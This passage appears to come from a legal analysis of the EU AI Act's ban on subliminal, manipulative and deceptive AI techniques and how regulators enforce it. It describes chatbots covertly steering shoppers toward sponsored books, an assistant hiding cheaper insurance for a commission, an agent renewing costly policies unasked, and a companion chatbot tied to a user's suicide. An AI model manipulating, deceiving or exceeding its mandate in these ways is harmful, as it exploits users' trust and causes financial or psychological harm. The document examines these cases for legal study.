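Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, argued for a broader definition of subliminal techniques. It covers any technique whose target is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs, even if they see the stimulus clearly. Under this definition, a make-up advertisement would use a subliminal technique if viewers knew it was trying to sell them make-up but didn't know its wording was chosen to suit their personality.

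They pointed out that a ban limited to unseen stimuli would miss personality-based advertising, digital nudges and biased search rankings. They also relied on the wording of a 2022 draft, which banned only subliminal techniques. But its preamble mentioned stimuli that nobody can perceive and then "other subliminal techniques", which implied that "subliminal" covered more than unseen stimuli.

An obvious objection to Bermúdez and colleagues' definition of "subliminal" is that hardly anyone knows how an advertisement works on them. They accept that the definition would cover messages a company had refined through repeated testing and personalisation. They reply that the technique alone would not be illegal, because the law also requires distorted behaviour and likely harm. This is a fair defence of the definition for legal purposes, but the definition still gives "subliminal" a very different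 meaning from what psychologists have tested.

Legislators then made a broad reading of "subliminal" largely unnecessary by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban in the final Act. They also changed the preamble's phrase about other subliminal techniques to "other manipulative or deceptive techniques", as reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 29*. That change removed the best textual argument for reading "subliminal" broadly.

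Even so, the European Commission describes subliminal techniques in almost the same terms as Bermúdez and colleagues, as influence whose presence, workings or effects people are unaware of. Most of its examples are conventional, such as flashed images and masked sounds. But it also lists drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, which a chatbot could do in plain text. Evidence about flashed words doesn't show whether that would work.

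Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, concludes that subliminal influence by a chatbot would be hard to prove in court, because users consciously read the text. He leaves open only one route, priming, for which he cites Bargh's walking experiment. For example, he suggests that a chatbot's talk of heaven might prime a mentally ill person for self-harm, but he concedes that such a claim would face a very high bar in court.

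The failed replications raise that bar further. They also make priming an unhelpful way to think about such conversations. If a chatbot tells a desperate person they will live together in heaven, it gives that person a false reason to act, and the harm can come from what the words mean.

### What the rest of the ban could reach

The manipulative and deceptive techniques are the more important part of the ban because they can include influence that people see. Covert selling like that in the e-book experiment, which involved uneven caveats more than false claims, is a good test. The European Commission takes consumer law as a guide here, and the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The experiment also had a large effect on choices, but it caused no significant harm, since the worst outcome was a less suitable book. The same technique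 applied to a high-interest loan could meet all four conditions.

The ban could also cover omissions. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options, so an assistant that hides cheaper insurance to earn a sales commission may impair that decision without saying anything untrue. An agent that renews an expensive policy by default, without asking, raises the same issue. In both cases, the loss would have to be serious for the person concerned.

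The law's treatment of disclosure only partly fits the experiments. According to the preamble, a technique can still fall under the ban if people are aware of it but cannot control or resist it, which makes sense given how little effect the labels had. But the European Commission also treats transparency as a sign of lawful persuasion and encourages companies to use it as a safeguard. A seller could therefore cite labels that had little effect as evidence of fair persuasion, and customers who bought something else as evidence that people could resist.

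Political influence is harder to fit under the ban. The guidelines' discussion of distorted behaviour includes effects on opinions and beliefs, so a slanted writing assistant might qualify as manipulative. But somebody who becomes slightly more favourable to fracking has not obviously suffered physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission mentions harm to society mainly as something that can add to individual harm.

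Long relationships with companion chatbots come closest to the Commission's examples, and the preamble includes harm that builds up over time. But Krook doubts that the ban would prevent such harm, because each conversation can seem insignificant. He discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blamed the chatbot, but the man was already in despair, which would make it difficult to prove that the chatbot caused his death.

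Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It would not protect people whom a model targeted simply because they were gullible or lonely. The Commission says exploiting loneliness may instead fall under the manipulation ban, which requires an impaired decision.

When a business sells to consumers, ordinary consumer law may be more useful than the AI Act. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices and, as the European Commission notes, does not require significant harm. A sponsor that secretly paid for e-book recommendations would probably face more legal risk under consumer law than under the AI Act, but consumer law would not help against a slanted political assistant.

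The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, this applies to systems launched from 2 August 2026. The disclosure tells people that they are talking to an AI, but not that it is trying to influence them. Every e-book shopper who talked to a chatbot could know that it was an AI, and the chatbots still sold sponsored books. Labels may even increase trust. Krook cites a Meta-funded study in which people trusted an application more when it was labelled as using AI.

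National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, changed who supervises some of the most widely used systems. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for certain systems built on general-purpose models and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines, as the National Law Review explains. The office also gained new powers of investigation, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

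No authority appears to have published a decision under the manipulation ban, so its most important terms remain untested. Regulators' powers to investigate may matter more than refining those terms. A transcript can show that a chatbot praised one hotel and raised doubts about another, but the instruction to do so, and the tests showing how many customers it swayed, would be in the company's own records.
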